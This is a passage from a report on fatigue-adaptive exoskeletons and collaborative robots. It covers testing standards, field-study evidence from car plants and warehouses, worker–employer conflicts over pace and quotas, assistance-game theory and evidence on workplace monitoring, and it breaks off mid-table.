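Other ASTM documents cover how to set up a test. The *Standard Guide for Quantitative Measures for Establishing Exoskeleton Functional Ergonomic Parameters* (2021) recommends measuring the same person with and without the device, so that differences between people do not distort the comparison. The manufacturer decides which measures apply, which is practical but could let a company avoid an unflattering one. The *Standard Practice for Establishing Exoskeleton Functional Ergonomic Parameters and Test Metrics* (2025) sets out what to measure over hours and days, days and weeks, and months and years. The *Standard Practice for Assessment Method for Exoskeletons in Tool Handling* (2025) calls for realistic tasks and, ideally, professional users.

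No ASTM standard appears to cover whether a fatigue estimate is valid. ASTM's *Subcommittee F48.02 on Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists 11 active standards and 8 proposed ones, including the back method that ASTM has since published. None of the titles mentions checking such an estimate. One proposal concerns the user's thinking and intent, which is closer to preference inference. In April 2022, ASTM (2022) began drafting another that would use EMG to assess shoulder exoskeletons. It could show whether a device reduces the wearer's muscle fatigue, but not whether the device's software estimates that fatigue correctly.

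ASTM is also drafting minimum performance criteria for exoskeletons. These would include only measurements of the user, such as physiological ones, so they seem to exclude the accuracy of the software. A manufacturer could probably meet all of these standards without reporting how often its fatigue estimate was wrong.

### Checking the fatigue estimate

*Workplace wearables* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health advises employers to consider the validity, reliability and usability of fatigue monitors, and where they will use them. A valid monitor measures what it is meant to, and a reliable one gives similar readings under similar conditions.

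Researchers could check an estimate of muscular fatigue by stopping people at random moments and testing their maximum strength. The amount of work and rest before each test should vary. If everyone worked at a steady pace and lost half a percent of their strength each minute, elapsed time alone would predict fatigue perfectly. If some people had rested and others had worked harder, elapsed time would be less accurate, but a good estimate would still reflect changes in their strength.

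Researchers should also test the software on people whose data it has never used, on several days, with sensors that have been taken off and put back on. They would need to repeat the test with the robot's help turned on, because help lowers the EMG signal.

A fatigue estimate is harder to check for the back than for an arm or leg. In the limbs, researchers can stimulate a nerve electrically and measure the resulting force, which does not depend on the person's motivation. *A method to quantify the reduction of back and hip muscle fatigue* (van Sluijs, Rodriguez-Cianca and colleagues, 2023) explains that this does not work for the torso muscles. Researchers have to rely on voluntary strength, EMG, heart rate and endurance. The software uses some of the same signals, so an error in a signal could appear in both the estimate and the check.

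### Muscle strain in the laboratory

GAO reviewed eight laboratory studies of exoskeletons. Six found that the devices reduced muscle strain by 7% to 87%, and two found no reduction. The range covers particular muscles in individual people who used different devices for different tasks, so an average worker should not expect an 87% reduction.

The experiment by van Sluijs and colleagues is a fairly typical test. Fourteen healthy people aged 21 to 35, recruited through a hospital, leaned forward at 45 degrees and held a box for 90 seconds, once with a passive back-support suit and once without it. The suit reduced muscle activity in the upper part of the lower back by 33%. The EMG frequency in the buttock muscles fell 44% more slowly with the suit, a sign that these muscles were tiring more slowly. Two of the six researchers worked for the suit's manufacturer.

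The researchers also chose the weight of the box to make sure people got tired. Most held 20% of their body weight, but five held 25% because the lighter box had not tired them enough on an earlier visit. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a suit slows fatigue. In an earlier study, everyone held 11 kilograms, and the researchers excluded six of the 12 participants because they showed no signs of fatigue. Both approaches measure the benefit for people whose muscles are tiring, but a warehouse that bought the suit for everyone would also give it to people whose job doesn't tire those muscles.

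Results for passive devices can't show whether adaptation is worthwhile. If a spring reduces muscle activity by 30% all day, a motor that adapts to fatigue has to do better than the spring, not just better than no assistance.

### Short tests at work

Testing in a real workplace solves some of these problems but makes measurement harder. In *Electromyography-based fatigue assessment of an upper body exoskeleton during automotive assembly* (2022), Gillette, Saadat and Butler tested a passive arm-support exoskeleton on the line at a Toyota factory in Canada. Sixteen experienced men practised with it for at least a week. The researchers then recorded their EMG during 16 overhead assembly jobs, usually while each man worked on ten cars with the exoskeleton and ten without it. Each recording took 10 to 12 minutes.

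The exoskeleton lowered muscle activity at the front of the shoulder by an average of 3.2 percentage points of maximum voluntary contraction (MVC). Activity in the biceps, upper back and lower back did not change significantly. The researchers also calculated a "fatigue risk value" for each muscle by subtracting a recommended limit from its average activity. The limit is lower for muscles that work more of the time. If the limit were 17% of MVC, a muscle averaging 20% would have a value of +3, and an exoskeleton that lowered its activity to 16% would change the value to −1.

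Five of the 16 jobs went from above the limit to below it. Four others improved but stayed above it, four had been below it from the start, and three hardly improved or got worse. The jobs with the most to gain involved more time with the arms raised to 135 degrees or more. An employer could use this to choose jobs for the device. The risk value predicts fatigue from muscle activity, and the researchers did not test whether the men had lost strength, so the figures don't directly show that the men were less tired.

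The construction study reported by Texas A&M Stories used longer sessions. Sixteen construction workers did their normal work for three hours with a prototype passive back exoskeleton and for three hours without it. Before and after each session, they identified hazards in pictures of building sites. With the exoskeleton, the workers had 37% less fatigue, and their hazard recognition improved by 29%. Workers whose fatigue increased less tended to improve more at recognising hazards.

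This makes a link between fatigue and attention more plausible, but does not show that one caused the other. An easier morning could have left someone both less tired and more alert. Workers also know whether they are wearing an exoskeleton, so their expectations may have affected the results. Finding a hazard in a picture is easier than noticing one while carrying a load across a building site.

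### The 18-month car-plant study

As of February 2024, the longest exoskeleton field study GAO had found followed Ford assembly workers for 18 months. Nussbaum, Kim and Smets compared workers who received a passive arm-support vest with others who did overhead work without one (*Effects of an arm-support exoskeleton on perceived work intensity, discomfort, usability, acceptance*). Smets worked at Ford, and a research partnership between Ford and Virginia Tech supported the study. According to *Usability, User Acceptance, and Health Outcomes of Arm-support Exoskeleton Use in Automotive Assembly*, the study started with 65 users and 133 controls at nine plants, but the final analysis covered 41 users and 83 controls at seven.

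The control group made 41 visits to the plant nurse (49 per 100 people) for strains and similar problems of the arms or back. The exoskeleton users made 6 (15 per 100). After adjusting for age, height and weight, the researchers estimated that the exoskeleton reduced the likelihood of a visit by 52%. None of the visits led to time off work, so the study can't show whether the exoskeleton prevented more serious injuries.

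GAO points out that 37% of the users and 38% of the controls left the study, mainly because they changed jobs or lost interest. The comparison could still be unfair, because people may have left the two groups for different reasons. If workers with sore shoulders were more likely to give up the vest, the remaining users would look healthier. But dropouts probably can't explain all of the difference. Even if each of the 24 users who left had made one visit, there would have been 30 visits among 65 users, or 46 per 100, which is still slightly below the rate for the controls who stayed.

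A bigger problem is that workers volunteered to wear the vest instead of being assigned to it at random. Those who volunteered may have been more careful with their shoulders, or less inclined to see a nurse. They also had regular contact with a specialist who adjusted the vest, and some may have mentioned an ache to the specialist instead of a nurse. Nussbaum and colleagues note that they did not account for how workers felt about the extra attention.

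The questionnaires found no clear overall difference between the groups in discomfort or in how hard the work felt. This doesn't rule out a real reduction in visits, since about 40% of the questionnaire data was missing. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which works if those answers follow the same patterns as the recorded ones, but would not work well if people in pain tended to skip the questionnaire. The jobs were also low to moderate in risk, so the vest had less room to make them safer.

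The researchers did not get reliable records of how long people wore the vest. Some wore it for a whole shift, and others only near the end or when they felt tired. Those who waited until they felt tired were adapting the help to their fatigue without sensors.

### Why laboratory benefits may shrink at work

GAO reports that many field trials last a month or less, but musculoskeletal injuries can take years to develop. Over that time, people change jobs and companies introduce other safety measures, which makes it hard to tell what effect the exoskeleton had. EMG is also difficult to interpret in a workplace, so researchers often have to ask workers how they feel instead.

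A device's benefits also depend on whether workers wear it. Workers told GAO that exoskeletons could be hot and uncomfortable, and many women had stopped using them because they fitted badly around the chest and hips. At some shipyards, workers needed arm supports only for short, specialised tasks and decided they weren't worth carrying from the lockers to the ship. A laboratory test that began with a researcher strapping someone into the device would not have revealed this problem.

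Veneman, of the medical device company Hocoma, and co-authors argue that large-scale adoption requires clear evidence of effectiveness. They recommend field studies of specific products with experienced workers, which would also reveal such practical problems.

Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, found similar gaps across 60 studies of workplace wearables, including motion sensors, wristbands and exoskeletons. Most of the studies were short or took place under controlled conditions, and there was little consistent evidence of a lasting fall in accidents. Nordqvist explains that the methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one overall estimate. The review covers too many kinds of devices to settle whether a particular exoskeleton works, but it shows that the shortage of long-term evidence extends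 well beyond fatigue-adaptive machines.

### Long-term data from industry

Sellers are more confident. Karl Zelik, who co-founded an exosuit company, presents exoskeletons in Occupational Health & Safety as a practical way to reduce injuries and retain workers, "backed by long-term field data". He has access to customers' experience but also a financial interest in how people interpret it. An employer who sees such data should ask how many workers it covers, what happened to those who stopped wearing the device, and whether a similar group worked without it.

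In its review of ergonomic sensors, which track posture without supporting the body, GAO looked at five case studies from one manufacturer. The studies reported no injuries over three to five months, but none gave the injury rate from before the sensors were introduced or used a randomly assigned comparison group, so they can't show whether the sensors reduced injuries.

Suppose 50 warehouse workers wore the sensors for four months. The lowest annual rate of serious musculoskeletal injuries in US warehouses from 2011 to 2020 was about 70 per 10,000 workers. At that rate, the expected number of injuries in the group would be 50 × 0.007 × 4/12, or about 0.12, and there would be an 89% chance of no injuries even if the sensors did nothing. One warehousing company compared six months with sensors to six months without, saw no change in its injury rate, and stopped using them.

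Whether workers keep using a device is also a useful test result. *User Experiences and Adoption Factors for a Back-Support Exosuit in Automotive Logistics* (2025) reports interviews with 24 workers after field tests of up to 18 months. Eleven were still using the suit, but the researchers had deliberately included people who had stopped, so this doesn't mean that 46% of all users would continue. The interviews do show that people can recognise a suit's benefits and still decide not to wear it.

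### Who takes part, and for how long

Many of the cobot experiments involved very few people: four for sawing, six for drilling and one for sharing force by posture and fatigue. Small groups can be enough to show that a controller works as its designers intended, but they are poor at revealing problems that affect a minority of workers. If a problem affects one worker in ten, the chance that nobody in a test will have it is:

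- 66% with 4 people (0.9⁴)
- 35% with 10 people (0.9¹⁰)
- 19% with 16 people (0.9¹⁶)

These figures are calculated as if the participants were a random sample of workers, which they usually aren't. Student participants may be fitter than older workers and have no habits from years of doing the job. A test with only men won't show whether a vest presses on the breasts. The Ford study excluded people with earlier shoulder disorders, which made the groups easier to compare but left out some of the workers who might want support most.

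Short sessions are also a problem because people are still getting used to the machine. In the Ford study, workers rated the vest's effect on their job performance somewhat more highly after one month than later, perhaps because it was new. Opinions could also improve with practice. A 20-minute session with an adaptive robot can't show whether people come to trust it, stop paying attention to it, or learn to avoid triggering it.

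### A trial that would test adaptation

A better trial would compare three versions of the same machine in the same jobs:

1. **Adaptive help** changes when the fatigue estimate reaches the trigger level.
2. **Fixed help** follows a schedule that ignores the worker's fatigue.
3. **Worker-controlled help** changes when the worker presses a button or turns a dial.

The fixed and adaptive versions should provide the same total amount of help, or the adaptive machine might do better simply because it helped more. Researchers could pair workers and replay the help that one person received from the adaptive machine to a partner in the fixed group. Both would get the same amount, but only the first would get it in response to their own fatigue. If the adaptive version still reduced strength loss more, part of the benefit would come from the fatigue estimate. Tests of jobs like sawing would also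 benefit from a version that takes over as soon as it has learned the stroke.

In the first stage, every worker could use each of the three versions for a month, in random order. This would let researchers compare people with themselves, as ASTM recommends. They could measure strength before and after shifts, and ask about discomfort and mental workload. A longer second stage would need separate groups, because an injury that started with one version could appear while the worker was using another.

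The number of workers depends mainly on how common the outcome is. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

worker-years per group = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly injury rates in the two groups. The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 30% reduction from 70 serious injuries per 10,000 workers, the rates are 0.007 and 0.0049, and each group needs about 21,000 worker-years, which is more than a prototype trial can provide.

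Nurse visits are much more common. The controls in the Ford study made about 0.33 visits per worker per year, and detecting a 30% reduction from that rate would take about 450 worker-years per group, or 300 people for 18 months. The new trial would need more people than this. Everyone in it would receive some help, so visits might be rarer to begin with. Colleagues who share a workstation also can't easily use different versions, so it would make sense to assign whole teams to one version. Teammates tend to have similar results, and with teams of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the trial would need almost twice as many workers (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).

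The machine should record how long people use it, every override, and every time someone refuses its help. Researchers should also ask workers for their reasons, because few overrides could mean that the help was good, the button was hard to reach, or workers feared being seen pressing it. They should keep these records from supervisors during the trial. They should also track the pace of work, since an employer who raised the daily target when the machine arrived could cancel out its benefits.

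Researchers should analyze people who stop using the machine as part of the group they were first assigned to. If half the workers abandon an adaptive exoskeleton because it is uncomfortable, an employer needs to know how much it helps the whole workforce, not just those who kept wearing it.

The comparison with worker-controlled help may matter most to the workers. If help triggered by pressing a button protected them as well as help triggered by a fatigue estimate, the employer could provide it without recording anything from their bodies.

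## Whom does the machine serve when worker and employer want different things?

Workers and employers often want the same things from a fatigue-adaptive machine, such as fewer injuries and less wasted effort. They disagree over how to use the effort it saves and who controls its settings. Most of the evidence on these disagreements comes from ordinary warehouse robots and simpler wearables, because few adaptive machines have left the laboratory.

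### Where their interests agree

A job-rotation trial at an Amazon warehouse in Washington suggests that workers' and employers' interests can fit together well. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), an investigation by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under its chairman, Bernie Sanders, describes the trial, which ran from April to June 2021. Workers who picked items from shelves spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. Their average rate dropped at first from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for three months, so chance may explain part of the result.

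An employer also has good reasons to want a machine that steps in before anyone asks. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and a manager who ignored a reliable warning of exhaustion would be hard to defend. Injuries are also expensive, as the insurance figures show. And a tired worker may endanger others. If two workers are carrying a steel beam and one loses their grip, the beam may land on the other's foot.

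And some people carry on when they should stop, out of pride, for a bonus, or because they don't want to leave the work to their teammates. In the puzzle study, people waited about two minutes to ask for help with something much less sensitive than exhaustion. One Amazon worker told the Senate investigators that she used a 30-second stretching break to eat so she could keep going.

### Taking a tired worker off the line

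The sawing team's proposal to take tired workers off the production line follows from this reasoning. *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* presents the proposal as a way to both keep people productive and prevent injuries.

The sawing arm's fatigue estimate is poorly suited to deciding when to remove a worker, because it rises and falls within minutes. If the company removed anyone who reached 0.9, the example worker from earlier, who can hold 20% activation for 300 seconds, would reach that limit after 139 seconds of steady effort, less than halfway to exhaustion. If the worker then rested for the minute it took a supervisor to walk over, the estimate would fall below 0.08, which is almost fresh. A removal rule would need an estimate of the fatigue that builds up over a whole shift.

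US employers already have to move some workers because of a measurement taken from their bodies. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, employers in general industry must temporarily move workers with high blood lead to jobs with little lead exposure. This applies when a worker's blood contains at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre in both a routine test and a follow-up, or an average of at least 50 over the last three tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) calls this medical removal protection.

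The lead rule is a useful model because it requires more than one test and moves the worker to safer work. But a blood test measures the harmful substance itself, while a fatigue estimate is only loosely related to injury. A second reading would also help less, because a displaced electrode would distort both readings.

Pay would matter as much as the accuracy of the fatigue estimate. A worker who lost wages whenever the estimate reached the limit would have a good reason to refuse the electrodes, or to rest just enough to stay below the limit.

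### Weighing output against strain

A less drastic response is to change the pace, and here the designer has to decide how much output is worth how much strain. Suppose a robot hands boxes to a worker and its software chooses the pace with the highest score:

score = w × pace − F × pace²

The pace is in lifts per minute, and F is the fatigue estimate, from 0 to 1. The weight w is the value that the designer gives to each extra lift. Squaring the pace makes strain rise faster than output, so doubling the pace quadruples the strain. The score is highest when

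pace = w / (2F)

At a fatigue estimate of 0.5, the robot sets a pace of 6 lifts a minute if w is 6, and 10 lifts a minute if w is 10. If the worker tires and the estimate rises to 0.6, those paces fall to 5 and 8.3.

Both robots slow down for a tired worker, so a salesperson could truthfully call both fatigue-adaptive. Yet the second robot sets a faster pace for the tired worker than the first does for the fresher one. A worker who sees the robot slow down can't tell from this how much weight the software gives to output.

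Some robot software already weighs productivity against strain on the worker. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a system that divides picking tasks between a person and a robot. Its cost function combines the total time for the job with a measure of physical load based on each object's height and weight and the worker's posture. *Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off between Human Cognitive Ergonomics* (2022) balances a cobot's speed against the worker's mental fatigue, estimated from heart-rate variability. The paper also cites earlier work that treats collaboration as a game in which the person's objective is to minimise stress and the robot's is to maximise productivity, which effectively puts the robot on the employer's side.

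Another approach is to maximise output and count strain only above a limit. In *Synergy Over Spiral*, Dhar and Saha (2025) simulated a warehouse worker and a cobot over a shift of 50 picking tasks. The cobot chose how much to help, and the worker then chose a normal or a fast pace. The cobot's score was the worker's output, minus a large penalty if the worker's fatigue went above 80. For the same output, the cobot therefore scored the same whether the worker's fatigue was 10 or 79.

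In the first version, the simulated worker lost all trust in the cobot, partly because the software counted help as a failure whenever the worker kept to a normal pace. Dhar and Saha then changed the rule so that any help that reduced the effort of a task built trust. Output almost doubled, from 50 to 98, but the worker's fatigue at the end of the shift was about 50 in both versions.

The simulated worker sped up because each pick brought a reward. A real worker on an hourly wage might get nothing for the extra 48. The penalty also didn't work as a firm limit. When the researchers added random problems, such as difficult picks and cobot failures, one version ended with fatigue at 87.5 and output back at 50.

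### A company's choice of objective

Amazon's internal research shows how a company can move from one objective to the other. Project Soteria first looked for policies to reduce warehouse injuries. According to the Senate HELP Committee, it recommended that Amazon continue to pause discipline for slow work and give workers more time off. Amazon's leaders rejected both ideas because the changes could slow the work. The project then looked for ways to "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold, an objective much like that of the cobot in the simulation.

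One analysis found that pickers could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282, a 21% increase, without more injuries. But this would require several changes, including full staffing and raising unpaid time off by more than 600%. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. Amazon rejected a proposal to add 10 to 15 seconds before each arrival of the robots that bring shelves to the pickers. These robots don't estimate fatigue, but they set the pace of a person's work, as an adaptive robot could.

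Amazon disputes the committee's account, saying that it never used Soteria, that its own economists found the analysis flawed, and that a judge in Washington found that regulators had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. It also notes that its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023 while deliveries became faster. That fall doesn't settle whether faster work causes injuries, because Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to faster work. The committee didn't have the data to check either side's analysis, so its documents are better evidence of which objectives Amazon considered than of how many injuries a faster pace causes.

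### Saved effort and the quota

Even a robot that gives strain a high weight may not leave the worker less tired if the employer raises the quota. Suppose a worker does 400 lifts a shift, each of which takes 10 units of effort. An exoskeleton cuts the effort per lift by 20%, to 8 units, and the employer then raises the quota by 25%, to 500 lifts:

- Before: 400 × 10 = 4,000 units
- After: 500 × 8 = 4,000 units

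If the device cuts the effort per lift by 20% and the employer raises the quota by 25%, from 400 lifts to 500, the worker's total effort stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The employer gets all the benefit as output, and the worker may be worse off, because there are 100 more lifts, each with its own bend and reach, and less time to recover between them. If the quota rose by only 10%, the employer would get 10% more output and the worker would spend 12% less effort (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88).

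GAO heard concerns that workers who feel less tired because of a wearable might come under pressure to do more in the same time, which could lead to repetitive motion injuries.

Ordinary warehouse robots provide some evidence that this worry is realistic. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study of Amazon warehouses by Brad Greenwood and colleagues. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, which cause people to miss work, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. In online posts, people who worked with robots described the job as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times higher. If a worker has to pick twice as many items, the robots must halve the effort per item to keep total effort the same.

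Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the gap in injuries. The robots also made the work more repetitive, which could cause strain even at the old pace. But a company that counted only injuries that led to days off work would see the improvement and miss the increase in sprains.

A fatigue-adaptive machine could make it easier for a manager to raise a quota, because a low fatigue estimate would show that the worker had effort to spare. Workers who knew this might want to look tired to keep their quota from rising.

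### Who sees the estimate

A robot can use a fatigue estimate without showing it to anyone. The sawing arm needs the current value to decide when to take over, and could then delete it. A company that wants to remove tired workers or compare teams has to send the estimate to a manager, who can then use it for other purposes.

GAO found no evidence in 2024 that companies were using data from wearables to punish workers, and union representatives said they had received no reports of problems. The representatives did worry about future misuse, for example that a worker might be reprimanded for making too many risky bends in a shift. The finding is reassuring about the posture sensors and exoskeletons that GAO examined, but less so about fatigue-adaptive machines, because most of the exoskeletons it examined were passive devices with springs that record no data about the wearer.

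GAO also heard concerns that wearables could shift the burden of safety from the company to the worker. Officials at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health saw a risk that some companies would use the devices to change workers' behaviour for reasons other than safety. With a fatigue-adaptive machine, this could happen when a manager interprets a high fatigue estimate. The manager might conclude that the job was too hard or that the worker was too weak for it, and couldn't tell which was right from the estimate alone.

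The Amazon team that reviewed Soteria found more injuries among slower workers and suggested that some people had a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury", which it called frailty. But according to the Senate HELP Committee, the team couldn't follow individuals over time and acknowledged that people might have slowed down because they were already hurt.

The same readings could matter in an injury claim. High fatigue estimates might support a worker who blamed the job for a shoulder injury, while a log showing that the worker had switched off the robot's help might support the employer. Either side could read too much into the log, because a fatigue estimate does not measure damage to the body. A worker would also need access to the log to use it, and officials told GAO that workers' access to such data and ownership of it were still open questions.

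### Assistants that serve one person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally describes a machine that helps a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. In this model, now called an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching what the human does.

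In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person only slightly prefers paperclips. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot might take this as a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that the person values both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 later. Because they share a reward, both have a reason to help the robot learn what the person values.

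The theory has advanced since then, but it still mostly deals with one human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the method from about ten possible goals to roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change over time, which would suit a worker who wants more help as the day goes on. However, the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts, so the assistant's actions can't affect it. A cobot's help, though, changes how tired the worker is and probably what they want next.

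A bigger difficulty in a factory is deciding whether "the human" is the worker or the employer. If it is the worker, the employer's wishes don't count. The mathematics would work equally well with the employer in that role, but then the worker's fatigue would matter only as far as the employer cared about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use employer and employee as an example of a different problem, in which both sides have their own desires.

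### Assistants that serve several people

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the theory to a robot that serves several people, or principals, with different preferences. The robot then needs a rule for combining them. It could maximise the total benefit or the benefit to whoever does worst, and these rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a worker and an employer rate three robot speeds from 0 to 10:

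| Speed | Worker | Employer | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Fast | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 |

The first rule selects the fast speed and the second the medium one. Both treat a point for the worker's comfort as comparable to a point for the employer's profit, which is a moral judgment that sensor data cannot settle.

The worker and the employer also have a reason to exaggerate their ratings. Under the first rule, a worker who rates the fast speed at 0 instead of 3 lowers its total to 10, so the robot chooses the medium speed. The employer can respond by rating both slower speeds at 0, which makes the fast speed win again. Fickinger and colleagues draw on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows, roughly, that any method of making a group decision can be manipulated in this way unless it lets one person decide or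 allows only two outcomes.

Measuring the body instead of asking for ratings wouldn't remove the incentive. A worker could tense an arm to raise the EMG reading, or stop early in the sawing arm's endurance test so that the robot took over sooner. An employer could claim that every order was urgent.

Fickinger and colleagues found a partial solution in which the robot learns from actions that have real consequences for the person who takes them. Someone who does a job badly to mislead the robot also suffers the bad result. Let β be the weight people give to the direct results of their own actions, relative to the robot's later actions. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to M, honesty is always the best strategy when β is greater than M. A smaller β can still help. In a simple vote with three people and three options, raising β from 0 to 1 cut the share of situations open to manipulation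 from a third to a ninth.

In a warehouse, the effort of misleading the robot would deter workers more than employers, because a worker who fakes fatigue has to strain, while a manager who asks for a faster robot doesn't have to lift the boxes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains that people give less weight to the immediate results of their demonstrations when the robot will act many times afterwards. Someone who trains a cobot for ten minutes and then works beside it for a year could therefore gain a lot by misleading it.

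### Who should hold the controls

One answer is to let the worker choose the pace, the amount of support and the fatigue level at which the machine adapts. The worker feels the strain and can allow for a sore wrist that the sensors miss. But these choices may give the worker little control if the employer still sets the quota. A quota of 4,000 lifts takes 400 minutes at 10 lifts a minute but 500 minutes at 8, which is longer than an eight-hour shift.

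Worker control also doesn't address the employer's concern that some people will keep working too long. As a reasonable compromise, the employer could set a maximum level of strain and let the worker choose any gentler setting. The employer would have a stronger case for stopping someone against their will when a mistake could hurt others, as when a heavy load hangs above a walkway, than when the only risk is to the worker.

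Limits on quotas control the pace of work directly. Another internal Amazon study, Project Elderwand, proposed a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect workers' lower backs. The average was 2,398. Software would have paused the work of anyone going too fast. Warehouses already count picks, so a limit like this doesn't require readings from workers' bodies.

The benefit is uncertain. The Senate HELP Committee reports an estimate that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The average number of picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate may simply be based on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to picks. The project's other figure, a 0.7% to 0.9% rise in risk for every 100 extra items, implies a reduction of only about 3% to 4%.

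Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says the forced breaks were ineffective in a pilot, but one of its witnesses testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. The pilot is therefore not evidence against limiting the pace.

Unions and management could also agree on the rules. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* argues for involving workers from the start of the design and cites Thomas Kochan of MIT, who recommends designing the technology and the work together. This would give workers a say in the weights and the quota before the company buys the robots.

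The NBA and its players' union, the NBPA, have agreed on rules for wearables, although basketball players have far more bargaining power than most warehouse workers. Sports Business Daily's *The Delicate Balance of Incorporating Player Tracking Data Into the NBA* (2017) describes the agreement they reached that year. Wearables were voluntary, players could not use them in games, and teams could not use the data in contract negotiations. Players also got full access to their own data, and a team that misused it could be fined up to $250,000, as Vice reported. The current agreement, which the NBPA says runs through the 2029–30 season, still requires players' consent for wearables at practice. Fox Sports reports that it also includes a list of approved products, and that the league and the union still disagree about using wearables in games.

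Even under these rules, the data could affect pay indirectly. The 2017 agreement allowed teams to use the data for tactics as well as health, according to Sports Illustrated's *NBA teams banned from using wearables data in contract negotiations, player transactions* (2017). A coach could therefore rest a player whose readings showed fatigue, and the player might have weaker statistics at the next contract negotiation. Similarly, a warehouse manager forbidden to use fatigue estimates to set pay could still use them to assign overtime, so an agreement would have to cover how shifts are assigned too.

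## What does evidence on workplace monitoring show?

Almost none of the research on workplace monitoring involves robots or exoskeletons that adapt to fatigue. Most of it concerns software that counts calls, keystrokes or items picked, or cameras and wearable sensors that give no physical help. This research can still show how people react when an employer records their work, and whether safety alerts are effective.

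Some kinds of workplace monitoring are more comparable to fatigue-adaptive robots than others. A camera that detects drowsiness in truck drivers is fairly close, because it estimates the driver's physical state and responds within seconds. But it tracks closing eyelids instead of tired muscles, and it can only warn the driver, while a cobot can take the load. Systems that track warehouse workers' pace resemble a robot that sets the pace of a job, although they measure output and not the body. Call-centre monitoring software has little in common with machines that assist heavy work, but much of the field evidence on stress comes from call centres.

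### Studies for and against

GAO's September 2025 report *Digital Surveillance* draws on 122 studies and on interviews with 11 organisations. Six are research organisations, three are advocacy groups and two are trade associations for the security industry. They include a union federation's technology institute but no warehouse or manufacturing company.

Of the 122 studies, 36 dealt with physical health and safety. Thirteen found that monitoring tools can alert workers to problems, 13 found that the tools can lower the risk of injury, and four found that they raised that risk.

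GAO's endnotes show that these groups overlap, so the 13 favourable studies and the four unfavourable ones can't be treated as separate evidence for and against monitoring. Seven studies appear on both favourable lists, and two of the four that found a higher risk of injury are also among the 13 that found a lower one. One of those two, on estimating construction workers' fatigue from forearm EMG and motion sensors, is the closest match to the sensing in a fatigue-adaptive machine, and GAO counts it in all three groups. This may not be a mistake, since the same tool can have benefits and risks, but we can't tell from the counts whether the benefits or the risks are larger.

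The lists also mix different kinds of research. One favourable paper describes the design of an antenna for tracking tags, and another is a protocol, a plan for running a study. Each counts as much as a trial with 10,000 workers would. The count also ignores the size of the effects, so thirteen small studies with one sprain prevented in each would outnumber four large studies in which a faster pace caused hundreds.

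A tool that can detect a problem may still miss it in use. GAO cites, as an example of a helpful alert, a steering wheel with sensors that could identify heart problems and sleepiness. NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, describes a test of a steering wheel that measures heart rate. Drivers kept moving their hands, so the system lost too much data and never raised a heart-rate alarm for fatigue, even when their driving was clearly impaired. The two wheels may be different products, but a robot handle with built-in heart sensors could lose data in the same way.

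GAO's interviews help explain why the studies' findings are mixed. Eight organisations said monitoring can reduce injuries when employers use it for safety, for instance to find a spill before someone slips. Seven said it can cause injuries when employers use it to track productivity and workers rush to keep up.

Another 38 studies covered mental health. Two found that people felt safer when their employer monitored for safety. Eight found that constant surveillance harmed mental health, and six found harm from a lack of transparency, such as leaving workers unsure what the employer collects, who sees it and how they use it. The Department of Labor recommended in 2024 that employers be open about these practices, in guidance it has since removed from its website.

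An employer can fix a lack of transparency more easily than it can end constant monitoring, because a fatigue-adaptive machine has to measure all the time. A robot that checked once an hour would miss a shoulder that reached the trigger level in 22 seconds, as in the earlier example. But the machine doesn't have to keep the measurements. The studies GAO reviewed often relied on workers' own reports, and few used clinical measures, so they are better evidence of distress than of illness.

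### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the size of an effect. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 groups of participants and found the following average correlations with monitoring:

| Outcome | All studies | Field studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
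|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
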